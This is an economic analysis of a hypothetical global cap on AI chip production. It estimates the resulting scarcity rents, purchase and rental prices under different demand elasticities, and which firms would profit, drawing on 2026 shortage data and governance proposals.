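# Scarcity rents, price rises and black markets under a cap on AI chip production

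## What a cap on AI chips would be and why it creates scarcity rents

A cap on AI chips is a legal limit on how many AI processors the world's manufacturers may make in a given period. No government has adopted one. Researchers and campaigners who think AI is advancing too fast have proposed caps and several similar measures, because AI systems need enormous amounts of computing power and only a handful of companies can make the chips that supply it. Under a cap, buyers would want more chips than makers could lawfully sell, so the price would rise above what the chips cost to produce. Whether a cap would hold depends a good deal on who receives the difference and what others would risk to get a share of it.

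### From design to rental

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations of AI. Most AI chips are used in data centers. The usual unit of AI computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

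Designers such as Nvidia, or Huawei in China, draw up the circuits, and many of them own no factory. A foundry fabricates the chips by printing the circuits onto silicon wafers and cutting the wafers into logic dies, the parts that calculate. The leading foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, supply high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory on a shared base of silicon. Server makers mount the packaged chips in racks with networking and cooling equipment, and data-center operators buy the racks. Many operators rent the chips out, and the rental price is what a user pays per hour for a chip.

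A shortage at one stage holds up all the others. The research group Epoch AI found that packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, regardless of the supply of dies and memory. These stages also have few buyers. Epoch AI estimates that four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, and a similar share of TSMC's advanced packaging. Inspectors would therefore need to visit only a small number of sites to count the world's AI chips.

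### A limit on yearly output, and limits that resemble it

A binding cap is a limit on output set below what chipmakers would otherwise produce and sell. Suppose that without a cap they would sell 10 million H100-equivalents next year at $30,000 each, and that 20 million are already in use. A cap of 12 million would have no effect. The hypothetical cap used from here on is 5 million, which would bind.

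Factory capacity already limits the output of AI chips in 2026. The think tank CNAS (2026) reported in May that American AI companies could not get enough chips, and that even an older model such as Nvidia's H200 takes up the same scarce manufacturing capacity as the newest ones. A cap would therefore bind only if it were set below what the factories can make, which is already less than buyers want. In a factory shortage, high prices pay for new factories that bring prices down after some years, but under a cap prices stay high because nobody may use new factories to exceed the limit.

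Three other kinds of limit are easy to confuse with a cap on yearly output, and they affect the market differently.

A limit on the installed stock would apply to all AI chips already in use. The hypothetical cap limits only new production, so the world's stock would still grow from 20 million to 25 million chips in the first year, minus any that owners retire. To freeze or shrink the stock, governments would have to take chips out of service.

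A limit on training runs restricts how much computation a developer may use to train one AI model. Chipmakers can still produce as many chips as they like, but each chip becomes less useful to developers who wanted it for large training runs. The limit therefore probably lowers chip prices, if it affects them at all.

A global cap on output would make AI chips scarce in every country. Limits on exports to one country, such as the American controls on sales to China, change where chips go without changing world output, so chips become scarce only there. This scarcity can lead to smuggling. According to FDD (2025), an American think tank, federal investigators believe a ring based in Houston shipped H200s and other high-end chips to Chinese customers in violation of the controls, and the Justice Department arrested two businessmen in the case.

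### How fixed supply turns into rent

In most markets, a higher price leads producers to supply more, which limits the price increase. Under a binding cap they can't supply more, so the price rises until enough buyers give up. How far it rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. If we assume an elasticity of one to keep the arithmetic simple, buyers as a group spend the same total, $300 billion a year, whatever the price.

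| Price per chip | Chips that buyers want per year |
|---|---|
| $30,000 | 10 million |
| $40,000 | 7.5 million |
| $50,000 | 6 million |
| $60,000 | 5 million |

At the old price of $30,000, buyers want 10 million chips, but the cap lets makers sell only 5 million. Buyers who value a chip at more than $30,000 would rather pay extra than go without, so they outbid the rest. At $40,000, buyers still want 2.5 million more chips than they can get. The bidding stops at $60,000, where buyers want only the 5 million chips that makers may sell.

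With more stubborn buyers the price would go higher. An elasticity of one half would take it to $120,000 under the same cap, while an elasticity of two would take it only to about $42,000. The general formula, if the elasticity *e* stays constant, is

*new price = old price × (old quantity ÷ capped quantity)^(1/e)*.

If a chip costs $30,000 to produce, including an ordinary return for the maker's investors, the other $30,000 of the new price is scarcity rent, the part of a price that exists only because supply is limited. Across 5 million chips a year, that rent totals $150 billion. Actual AI chips sell for well above their cost even without a cap, because their designers face little competition, so their price under a cap would include that existing profit as well as the scarcity rent.

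The rent is a transfer from buyers to somebody else, but the cap also causes a loss that nobody recovers. On the demand assumed here, the 5 million chips that makers no longer produce each year would have been worth about $208 billion to their buyers and would have cost $150 billion to make, so the net loss is about $58 billion a year. Supporters of a cap accept this loss in return for slower AI development. The rent, also $150 billion, does not itself slow development.

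Who that is depends on the rules:

- If makers may charge what the market will bear, they sell at $60,000 and keep the rent.
- If a maker needs a quota for each chip and the quotas are tradable, makers will bid up to $30,000 for one, and the rent passes to whoever held the quotas at the start.
- If the state auctions the quotas, it collects roughly the same sum.

A government might try to prevent this by ordering makers to keep charging $30,000. Buyers would still want twice as many chips as there were, and those who got one would have paid $30,000 for something worth $60,000. They could take the rent in cash by reselling the chip, or as cheap computing by keeping it. If the government then banned resale, the gain would tempt people who were willing to break the law, and a smuggler would collect the rent minus compensation for the risk. These rules would not close the gap between what a chip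 costs and what the next unserved buyer would pay for it, because only more chips or less demand can do that.

People competing for the rent can waste part of it, for instance on lobbying for quotas, on bribes or on months spent in a queue. The gap between cost and price also rewards anyone who secretly makes an extra chip for $30,000 and sells it for $60,000, so the rent affects how hard the cap is to enforce as well as who gets the money.

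### What the existing proposals would limit

The literature on governing AI through computing power contains little about any of this. The exception is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of policy options that not all of its authors endorse. One option is a regulation that caps the amount of AI computing power makers can produce each year. This would limit the computing power available for AI at any given time and slow its growth, possibly giving safety research time to catch up.

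Sastry and colleagues call such a quota crude. They expect it to raise prices and to do the most harm to those who already struggle to afford computing power. They also expect it to discourage investment in factories, which would be a problem if governments later wanted more chips, since a new factory takes years and billions of dollars to build. A quota alone would also give governments no control over who gets the chips, except by pricing some buyers out.

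They doubt, however, that chipmakers would gain. In theory a government quota can raise an industry's profits by restricting output, as a cartel does, and producers often lobby for one. But AI chipmaking is so concentrated, they argue, that its firms can already set prices largely as they like, and a further cut in output would probably lower their profits and turn them into powerful opponents of the quota. The argument is sound for a single seller who has already chosen the most profitable output, but weaker if competition between designers has kept output above that level. In the example above, makers take in the same $300 billion for half as many chips, so their profits rise. If demand were much more elastic, revenue would fall, and firms that had high margins before the cap could end up worse off. Either way, each chip sold earns a rent, but that rent may not make up for the sales the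 makers lose.

The second option in the survey is a "compute reserve". One or more governments would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at fair market value, then resell or rent them out at a pace they choose. The reserve might, for example, release half of what buyers had ordered and hold the rest for at least six months, perhaps using the stored chips for work that does not speed up AI. This would limit the flow of chips into use without limiting production. In the running example, the reserve would pay $300 billion for 10 million chips and release 5 million at $60,000 each, recovering the $300 billion. The state would collect the whole scarcity rent but spend it on 5 million chips that lose value in storage. Sastry and colleagues list that loss of value among the drawbacks, along with the large sums needed up front and the likelihood that the reserve's purchases would raise prices.

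*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) offers a fuller design for a production cap, with the aim of giving governments a "pause button" to halt dangerous training runs. An international agreement would coordinate a limit on the number of high-performance chips made worldwide. Producing countries or blocs, such as the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, would divide their quotas among domestic manufacturers, each of which would need a license. Firms that exceeded their quota could be fined or lose their license or their access to essential machines and design software. Inspectors would check the record of each batch of wafers against factory output and shipments.

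Their account of production controls does not discuss prices, although two of their three precedents aimed to support or raise them. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, limits output largely to support the price of oil. The American farm law of 1933 paid farmers to grow less so that crops would sell for more. The third precedent is the yearly quota that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled medicines, based on projected legitimate use. A binding cap on chips would instead be set deliberately below legitimate demand, and the way each country divided its quota among manufacturers would determine who received the rent.

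Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, drafted a complete treaty that mainly limits how chips are used. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, slightly below the scale of leading openly available models in 2025, and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move into a monitored facility. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to where they are installed, and production would stop only at plants where such tracking proved impossible. The drafters considered ending all chip production but decided that the benefit did not clearly justify losing the safe uses of AI as well. The treaty would, however, allow its Executive Council, at first the United States and China, to limit total yearly output. Until the council used that power, the treaty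 would create little scarcity rent and might well make chips cheaper. The drafters acknowledge that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they do not work out how the council's power would affect prices.

The AI researcher David Krueger went much further in April 2026 and called on governments to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them. This would amount to an output cap of zero combined with a cut in the installed stock. He does not analyze rents, but he suggests buying out the companies and paying people who hand in unaccounted-for chips, possibly well above the normal price. Once production ended, the government would have to outbid clandestine buyers for hidden chips, and the price those buyers offered would include the scarcity rent.

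The most detailed recent plan is "Plan A" in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who present the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, summarizes the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips. They would tell the few companies that design and make chips to deliver only to licensed customers, whose data centers both countries could audit. They would also track down existing chips and move them into audited data centers. The plan would limit who may own chips and how capable an AI model those owners may train, but in Alexander's account the amount of computing power keeps growing quickly.

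Plan A is therefore closer to an export control than to a cap. Licensed customers could buy as much as the factories supplied, and mainly people without a license would pay a premium. In a companion essay, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander guesses that the rules would make AI chips "a few percent" more expensive. His guess covers the burden of registration and inspections, so it would not apply to a cap that halved output, even though the two governments could enforce such a cap with the same licenses and factory inspectors.

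## Estimating how far chip and rental prices would rise

The cap of 5 million chips used so far kept the arithmetic short by assuming that makers sell at cost. Real makers charge far more than that, and demand grows every year, so an estimate for an actual cap needs more care. It takes four steps:

1. Project how many chips buyers would want each year at the current price if there were no cap.
2. Divide that number by the cap.
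3. Choose a price elasticity of demand.
4. Compute the new price.

The last step uses the formula already given, rearranged to show the price as a multiple of the old one:

*new price ÷ old price = (quantity wanted at the old price ÷ cap)^(1/elasticity)*

### A larger running example

From here on, this report uses a larger hypothetical cap in place of the first one. Suppose that without a cap, makers would sell 20 million AI chips a year at $40,000 each. Each chip costs $10,000 to produce, and governments cap production at 10 million a year. For simplicity, all the chips are of one standard type.

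These round numbers are plausible. JPMorgan estimated in June that makers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026). A chip that costs $10,000 and sells for $40,000 has a gross margin of 75 percent, and Nvidia's gross margin in the quarter to October was 74.8 percent, according to *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (TechPowerUp, 2026). Sales of 20 million chips at that price would bring in $800 billion a year. Nvidia alone took in $107.6 billion from data centers that quarter, an annual rate of about $430 billion, so $800 billion for the whole industry may be low for 2027.

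Buyers want twice as many chips as the cap allows. What that does to the price depends on the elasticity.

| Elasticity | New price | Added rent per year | Buyers' total spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $160,000 | $1.2 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| 1 | $80,000 | $400 billion | $800 billion |
| 2 | about $56,600 | about $166 billion | about $566 billion |

The added rent is the rise in price multiplied by the 10 million chips sold. It excludes the $30,000 margin that makers already earned on each chip before the cap.

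### Projecting demand, and what happens when the cap stands still

In a shortage, shipment forecasts understate demand because they reflect what factories can make, which is less than what buyers want. CNAS quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying in November 2025 that demand for its advanced production was about three times what the company could supply. Orders, however, can overstate demand. During the pandemic, chip buyers double-booked to make sure of getting something, and manufacturers who believed the orders built too much. True demand probably lies somewhere between shipments and orders, and the price estimate depends heavily on the figure chosen. With JPMorgan's 23.3 million chips as the baseline, the 10 million cap and an elasticity of one give a price of $93,200. If buyers really wanted 50% more chips, about 35 million, the price would be $140,000.

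How far prices would rise also depends on the unit in which the cap is counted. JPMorgan's figures imply that the number of chips will grow by 43 percent in 2027. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia's management expects revenue to grow by about 75 percent in its fiscal year 2028, most of which falls in 2027. CNAS puts the growth in AI computing capacity produced at more than threefold a year. These figures differ mainly because each new generation of chips does more and costs more. A cap counted in H100-equivalents would therefore fall behind demand much faster than one counted in chips. The gap would grow more slowly than the threefold figure suggests, because part of that growth happens as computing gets cheaper each year, and the formula uses growth in demand at a constant price.

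Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed cap soon becomes much more restrictive. The next table assumes that the quantity buyers want at $40,000 grows by 40 percent a year while the cap stays at 10 million.

| Year | Wanted at $40,000 | Price at elasticity 0.5 | Price at elasticity 1 | Price at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 million | $160,000 | $80,000 | $56,600 |
| 2 | 28 million | $314,000 | $112,000 | $66,900 |
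| 3 | 39 million | $615,000 | $157,000 | $79,200 |
| 4 | 55 million | $1.2 million | $220,000 | $93,700 |

At an elasticity of one, the price grows as fast as demand, by 40 percent a year. At one half it nearly doubles every year, and at two it rises by about 18 percent. Buyers would switch to hardware outside the cap long before the price of such a chip reached $1.2 million. The price at which they switch, called the backstop price, is the upper limit for every column. Software that needs less computing would also slow the price rise.

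A government can keep the price at its first-year multiple by raising the cap each year in step with demand. This would slow AI development by a fixed proportion, while a constant cap slows it more each year. A proposal for a constant cap should therefore state the price expected in year four as well as in year one.

### From the price of a chip to an hourly rent

Newspapers and index companies mostly follow the rental price, which is linked to the purchase price through the owner's yearly cost. Someone who buys a chip to rent it out has to recover the interest on the money tied up in it, the value the chip loses during the year, and running costs such as electricity. If owners compete for tenants, then roughly

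*yearly rent = chip price × (interest rate + share of value lost in the year) + running costs*

If the interest rate is 10 percent and a chip loses 30 percent of its value in a year, the owner of a $40,000 chip needs $4,000 for interest and $12,000 for the loss of value. The total is $16,000 a year, or $1.83 an hour if the chip is never idle, before running costs.

If the cap doubled the chip's price and changed nothing else, this part of the rent would double too, to $3.65 an hour. But a cap also makes chips lose value more slowly. An AI chip usually still works after three or four years, but it loses value because growing numbers of newer, better chips push down the rent it can earn. Under a cap, new chips are fewer and more expensive, so people keep renting old ones for longer. If demand grows fast enough, an old chip may even gain value.

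An example shows how large this effect could be, assuming as before that 20 million chips are already in use, and ignoring retirements. After one year there would be 40 million chips without a cap and 30 million with it. The cap would halve output but leave renters with only a quarter less computing, so at an elasticity of one, rent would be a third higher. By the fourth year, with demand growing 40 percent a year, the stock would be 60 million instead of 162 million, and rent would be 2.7 times its uncapped level.

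That multiple averages just under two over the four years, so a first-year buyer who expects the cap to last can afford about twice the old price, even though rents have barely begun to climb. The yearly-cost formula gives the same answer. A rent one third higher, about $21,300 a year, covers the yearly cost of an $80,000 chip if the chip loses about 17 percent of its value that year rather than 30 percent.

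Purchase prices would jump as soon as buyers believed the cap would hold, while rental prices would rise more gradually, over several years. A regulator who watched only rental prices in the first year would underestimate what an illegally made chip was worth.

Running costs make the chip's part of the rent rise by a larger factor than the full rent. Suppose the full rent before the cap is $2.50 an hour, of which $0.67 covers running costs and $1.83 pays for the chip. To make renters give up half their computing at an elasticity of one, the rent must double to $5.00. Running costs stay the same, so the chip's part must rise to $4.33, a factor of 2.4. Demand for chips is therefore less elastic than demand for computing, and an analyst who measures elasticity on rents should lower it before using it to predict chip prices.

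### The shortage of 2026 as a test

CNAS attributes the factory shortage of 2026 to cautious investment. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and a new factory takes two to four years to build. Since late 2025, TSMC has run the production lines for today's most advanced AI chips near or above their planned capacity. Supply still grew by about 60 percent, on JPMorgan's figures, but demand grew faster.

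Rents had been falling before that. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported that the rent for one AI chip fell from about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 to $2.80 later. In June 2025, the paper *Inference economics of language models* (2025) took $2 an hour as a reasonable figure for an H100. The market turned in early 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the research firm SemiAnalysis, described high prices and almost nothing to rent. The investor Tunguz (2026) recorded a 48 percent price rise in two months for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300. In the same period, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, raised its prices by 20 percent and its minimum contract from one year to three.

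The readings below come from different indexes, so they show the direction and rough size of price changes but don't form a continuous series. The later readings are from two EconoTimes articles, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and from Сизов (2026), *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

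| When | Chip | Price per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | H100 | $2.00 (assumed) | *Inference economics of language models* |
| First half of 2026 | B200 | $2.75, then $4.08 two months later | Tunguz |
| Early September 2026 | B200 | $6.38 | Ornn index, in Сизов |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | EconoTimes |
| Late November 2026 | H100 | $2.95 | EconoTimes |
| Late November 2026 | H200 | $6.88 | EconoTimes |
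| Late November 2026 | B200 | $9.52 | EconoTimes |
| Early December 2026 | B200 | $8.92 | Ornn index, in Сизов |

The B200's rent roughly tripled within the year. The H100's rent rose less, but the chip dates from 2023, and its rent would have kept falling in an ordinary market. The H200's rent is more than twice the H100's, although the two chips have essentially the same processor. The H200 has more high-bandwidth memory, which was in short supply, so some of the scarcity in 2026 probably came from a shortage of memory. A cap that counted only processing power would treat the two chips as nearly equal despite the gap in their rents.

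Nvidia described the same pattern on its earnings call of November 17. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors that customers were renewing multi-year leases on Hopper chips, the generation of the H100 and H200, at up to twice the original price. She also said that rents for the B300 had risen by more than 60 percent since its launch, and that every cloud company Nvidia supplies was using its Nvidia chips at full capacity. Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026) has a partial Chinese transcript of the call. Nvidia benefits if people think its chips hold their value, so "up to twice" may describe its best case. Still, these increases match the direction of the indexes and support the argument that old chips lose value slowly when new ones are scarce. CNAS also reports that Meta plans to keep some older data centers running longer because it can't get new servers fast enough.

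Rents on chips Nvidia had already sold shot up, but the company's own prices rose no faster than its costs, since its gross margin slipped by 0.2 points in the quarter. It forecast a margin of 71 to 72 percent for the next quarter. In *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租*, 王 and 谭 (2026) report Kress as saying that all customers pay the same price and that deliveries of scarce chips depend on whether a customer's site is ready and its funding secure. The formula predicts the price that would clear the market, but a seller that wants to keep its long-term customers may charge less than that for years. Under a cap, too, the maker's list price could be a poor guide to what a chip is worth, and rental and resale prices would be better guides.

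In late November the mood changed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden overhang of supply. SemiAnalysis told clients in the same week that it saw the first signs of a broader cooling in prices. Parekh lists what had happened:

- SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips in large numbers, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, close to what its largest customers already paid.
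- Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, some 23 percent below the going rate.
- Ornn's index for the B300 stood 24 percent below its October peak. Its indexes for the H200 and B200 had fallen 16 and 9 percent from their peaks in early November.

Much of the explanation was political. The US government had just barred Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centers in Southeast Asia, and SemiAnalysis expected the chips they could no longer rent to be offered to customers in the United States. SpaceX also had reasons to hurry, since most of its leases are short and many new Nvidia chips are due in 2027. A few days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* added that some startups seemed to have committed to more servers than they could use.

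By early December the slump looked small. The head of markets at Ornn described a single dip when the new rule took effect, and the head of research at Silicon Data, another index company, saw no effect on demand, according to Сизов. The chief executive of one rental company guessed that the rule might return about one gigawatt of computing to the market. By comparison, *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts more than 50 gigawatts of new data centers in 2027 and warns that the shortage could then move to chips.

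The rule cut sellers off from some demand without adding any chips. That was enough to make them negotiate because they also expected many more chips the following year. Under a global cap, owners would have little reason to cut rents in anticipation of new supply, and if demand fell in one place, they would probably rent their chips to other tenants at nearly the same price.

### Why rental indexes disagree

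The reported price of renting an H100 depends on which providers and prices are counted. For mid-October, EconoTimes gave $2.74 an hour based on completed rentals at smaller, specialized cloud companies, with more weight on large deals and an adjustment for outliers. It also gave $3.53, the median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a study of what AI costs a company's security team, used about $8 in its calculations, which was the average list price at the three biggest cloud companies in September. Large clouds tend to leave their list prices alone while smaller rivals move with the market, as TrendForce observed when rents were falling in 2025. An index that mixes the two groups will therefore move less than one built on small providers alone.

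The gap between the cheapest and the most expensive providers has also widened sharply, according to Tunguz, so a price index now depends more on which providers it covers. Prices vary with the size of the order too. Until November, SpaceX charged small renters far more per chip than it charged Anthropic or Google.

Contract length probably makes the biggest difference. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data-center companies earn per megawatt of capacity with the length of their contracts. Contracts of three to six months paid about $40 million a year. Recent three-year contracts at one company paid a little over $20 million, and five-year contracts paid between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Spread over five years, building a megawatt costs between $8.6 million and $11.4 million a year. So customers on the shortest contracts paid roughly two to four times as much as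 those who committed for five years, and the cheapest five-year contracts brought in about as much as building costs. Part of the gap may arise because some contracts predate the worst of the shortage. The rest suggests that data-center companies and their customers both expect the shortage to pass.

Short-term rents in 2026 may therefore be a reasonable guide to what every renter would eventually pay under a cap. If nobody expected the shortage to ease, owners would have no reason to accept less for a five-year lease, and long-term rents would rise toward short-term ones.

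The indexes agree more on the direction of price changes than on their size. In the three months to early December, Ornn's B200 price rose by 40 percent, while SemiAnalysis's rose by 20 percent, from $5.52 to $6.62. Elasticity estimates will therefore differ greatly depending on which index is used.

### How weak the evidence on elasticity is

All the prices above depend on the elasticity of demand for AI computing, which nobody has estimated precisely. Theoretical work tends to assume a value. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), which models a cryptocurrency whose mining doubles as AI computing, shows that total spending rises as the price falls if the elasticity is above one. Some of its results depend on this condition, but the paper does not measure whether real buyers meet it.

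The 2026 market offers some hints, one of them from the price of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge for their models. Kress told investors that token prices had fallen by nearly 60 percent since May, and that weekly use on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many models, had grown 3.5-fold in three months. Dividing the logarithmic change in use by that in price gives a demand elasticity of about 1.4. This estimate is very rough because the two periods differ, OpenRouter is one channel that may be taking customers from others, and usage would have grown without any price cut as AI agents improved.

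Spending data suggest a lower elasticity. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that AI use surged after the price cuts while growth in spending on AI slowed sharply. The economist he interviewed, who studies business spending at the payments company Ramp, finds that the heaviest users are slowing their spending the most. The investment firm Galaxy argues in *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* that companies spend their savings from cheaper models on more tokens, so use grows even on a flat budget. A flat budget means an elasticity of exactly one. If demand is also growing for other reasons, the response to price alone must be weaker than the totals suggest.

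However, the elasticity of demand for tokens is weak evidence of how many chip-hours buyers would give up if the price of a chip-hour doubled, because better software can make tokens cheaper even while the chips that produce them get more expensive. This happened between late August and late November 2026, when the B200's rent rose by 48 percent while Anthropic's token prices fell by 49 percent, according to Parekh's figures.

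A second estimate starts from the chips themselves. If demand was three times supply in November 2025, as TSMC's chief executive put it, and the B200's rent then rose from $2.75 to $8.92, the formula implies an elasticity of about 0.9. This estimate, too, could be far off in either direction. If buyers padded their orders, the true shortage was smaller and the elasticity is lower. Older chips also kept working, so the world lacked less than two thirds of the computing it wanted, which lowers the elasticity too. If demand kept growing during 2026, the elasticity is higher. Using SemiAnalysis's December price of $6.62 instead of Ornn's $8.92 also raises it, to about 1.25.

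The price elasticity of demand can be very low, as it is for memory chips. Some prices for ordinary memory rose by more than 600 percent in 2025, according to CNAS, yet analysts expected PC sales to shrink by only 11 percent and smartphone sales by only 13 percent the following year. Memory is a small part of a laptop's cost, so laptop buyers hardly react to its price. AI chips are a much larger part of a data center's cost, so their buyers should react more to price.

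Buyers can also pay only so much. At an elasticity of one half, they would spend $1.6 trillion a year on half as many chips as they wanted. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, some of it in buildings and power. Buyers who reach their credit limit behave as if they had a fixed budget, which again means an elasticity of one. Others would have left the market by then. CNAS expects rich AI companies to absorb higher prices while academic researchers drop out. A single constant elasticity doesn't account for this difference between buyers, and the elasticity may well change as the price rises.

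A reasonable planner would use one as the central value but also prepare for one half and two. Under the example cap, that range of values gives a first-year price between $57,000 and $160,000. This price range is too wide for fixing a budget or a schedule of fines in advance.

Prices in the first year of an actual cap would narrow the range of estimates. If chips settled at $100,000, for instance, the elasticity would be about 0.76, and a 40 percent rise in demand would take the price to roughly $156,000 in the second year. This calculation still relies on the guess that buyers would have wanted 20 million chips at the old price. Nobody can observe that quantity once the cap binds, so the guess behind each later estimate would be more out of date.

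## Working out which companies would collect the extra profit

Under the example cap, makers would sell half as many chips at a higher price. If the price rose far enough, their profits would rise too, and opponents could fairly call the cap a cartel run by governments. In the 1980s, governments limited imports of cars, steel and computer chips by giving each foreign producer a quota. In *Foreign Profits and the Political Economy of Quotas*, Godek (1991) described the results as international cartels that governments had helped to form and then policed.

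### When a cap would raise profits

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to produce less so that the price rises. They can gain from this because each firm, acting alone, produces more than is good for the group. With five equal chip designers and an elasticity of one, a designer that makes 1 percent more chips raises total output by 0.2 percent and lowers the price by about 0.2 percent. Its revenue grows by about 0.8 percent, while each rival's falls by about 0.2 percent. The rivals' loss doesn't reduce its own profit, so it makes the extra chips, and the others do the same. Antitrust law generally forbids them to agree on a cut, and if they agreed in secret, each would be tempted to cheat. A cap would require the cut by law, and its inspectors would protect each firm from cheating by the others.

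A monopolist already at its most profitable output, by contrast, can only lose from a forced cut.

The chip industry lies somewhere between these two cases. Feenstra (1995), in *Estimating the Effects of Trade Policy*, describes such industries with a number for how firms behave. The number is zero under perfect competition. For equal firms that each choose their own output, it is one divided by the number of firms, so it is one for a monopolist. Then

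*profit margin as a share of price = conduct number ÷ price elasticity of demand*

The margin in the running example is 75 percent. If the elasticity is 4/3, the conduct number is one, so $40,000 is the price a monopolist would choose. If the elasticity is one, the conduct number is 0.75, so competition or restraint is keeping the price below the monopoly level. If the elasticity is two, the conduct number would be 1.5, which is impossible when sellers set output freely, because even a monopolist would charge only $20,000. The price could still be $40,000 if a lack of factory capacity limited output, as it did in 2026.

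The next table treats the whole supply chain as one seller with costs of $10,000 per chip. Before the cap, this seller earns $600 billion a year.

| Elasticity | Price under the cap | Profit under the cap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $160,000 | $1.5 trillion | +150% |
| 1 | $80,000 | $700 billion | +17% |
| 4/3 | about $67,300 | $573 billion | −5% |
| 2 | about $56,600 | $466 billion | −22% |

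The industry gains if the elasticity is below about 1.24 and loses if it is higher. The central estimate of one implies a gain, but the margin is too small to rely on.

Even when a cap reduces sellers' profits, the loss may be small. At an elasticity of 4/3, a cap that halved the number of chips a monopolist sold would reduce its profit by less than 5 percent. Its revenue would fall by $127 billion, but it would save $100 billion in production costs. A cap of 5 million chips, a quarter of the original output, would reduce its profit by only 14 percent.

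Two assumptions may make these results too favorable to sellers. The first is that the elasticity stays constant as the price rises. If demand were a straight line with an elasticity of one at the starting point, the price would rise only to $60,000 and profit would fall to $500 billion. The second is that a chip costs $10,000 to make. Nvidia earns its 75 percent margin after paying suppliers who make large profits themselves, so the true cost to the whole supply chain is probably lower. At a constant elasticity of one, the gain from the cap equals the production cost saved, so if a chip cost $5,000, the gain would be $50 billion instead of $100 billion.

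The foreign producers in Godek's numerical example could accept deeper cuts than chip designers could. They earn the most when a quota cuts their sales by 31 percent, and they earn more than they did before the quota until the cut exceeds 61.5 percent. But they compete fully before the quota, so they have a lot to gain from restricting output together, while chip designers already earn much of what a cartel could offer them.

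### Who gained from the shortage of 2026

The chain's profit is divided very unevenly. The table gives results for the third quarter of 2026, which for Nvidia ended in late October.

| Company | Main role | Operating margin | Revenue growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | chip design | 67% | 103% |
| TSMC | wafers and packaging | 59% | 51% |
| SK Hynix | memory | 80% | 328% |

The Nvidia figures come from the company's own accounts, the TSMC figures from 박 (2026), *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, and the SK Hynix figures from Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. All three companies also sell products unrelated to AI chips, so the margins are only a rough guide to the profit on each part of a chip.

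Memory makers raised their prices the most. SK Hynix's operating margin rose to 80 percent, from about 47 percent a year earlier as implied by its growth rates. The margin rose because demand for AI memory pushed up prices and sales of the company's more valuable products, according to Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand*. SK Hynix's profit for the quarter was $62.8 billion, not far below Nvidia's $77.5 billion, on about two thirds of Nvidia's revenue.

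Nvidia's operating margin rose only from 63 to 67 percent over the same year. Its profit more than doubled mainly because it sold more.

The company with the scarcest product doesn't always take the largest share of the rent, as TSMC's restraint shows. Its chief executive called its wafers the bottleneck of the whole industry, and CNAS cites reports that it turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. TSMC could have auctioned its wafers, but it kept some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. Its gross margin fell from the previous quarter to 66.4 percent. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to larger shipments from its newest production process.

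### How the rent moves with the quota

Margins in 2026 are a poor forecast of margins under a cap, because different things would be scarce. Under a cap on finished chips, TSMC and the memory makers would have spare factory capacity, but permission to make chips would be scarce, so whoever held that permission could charge for it.

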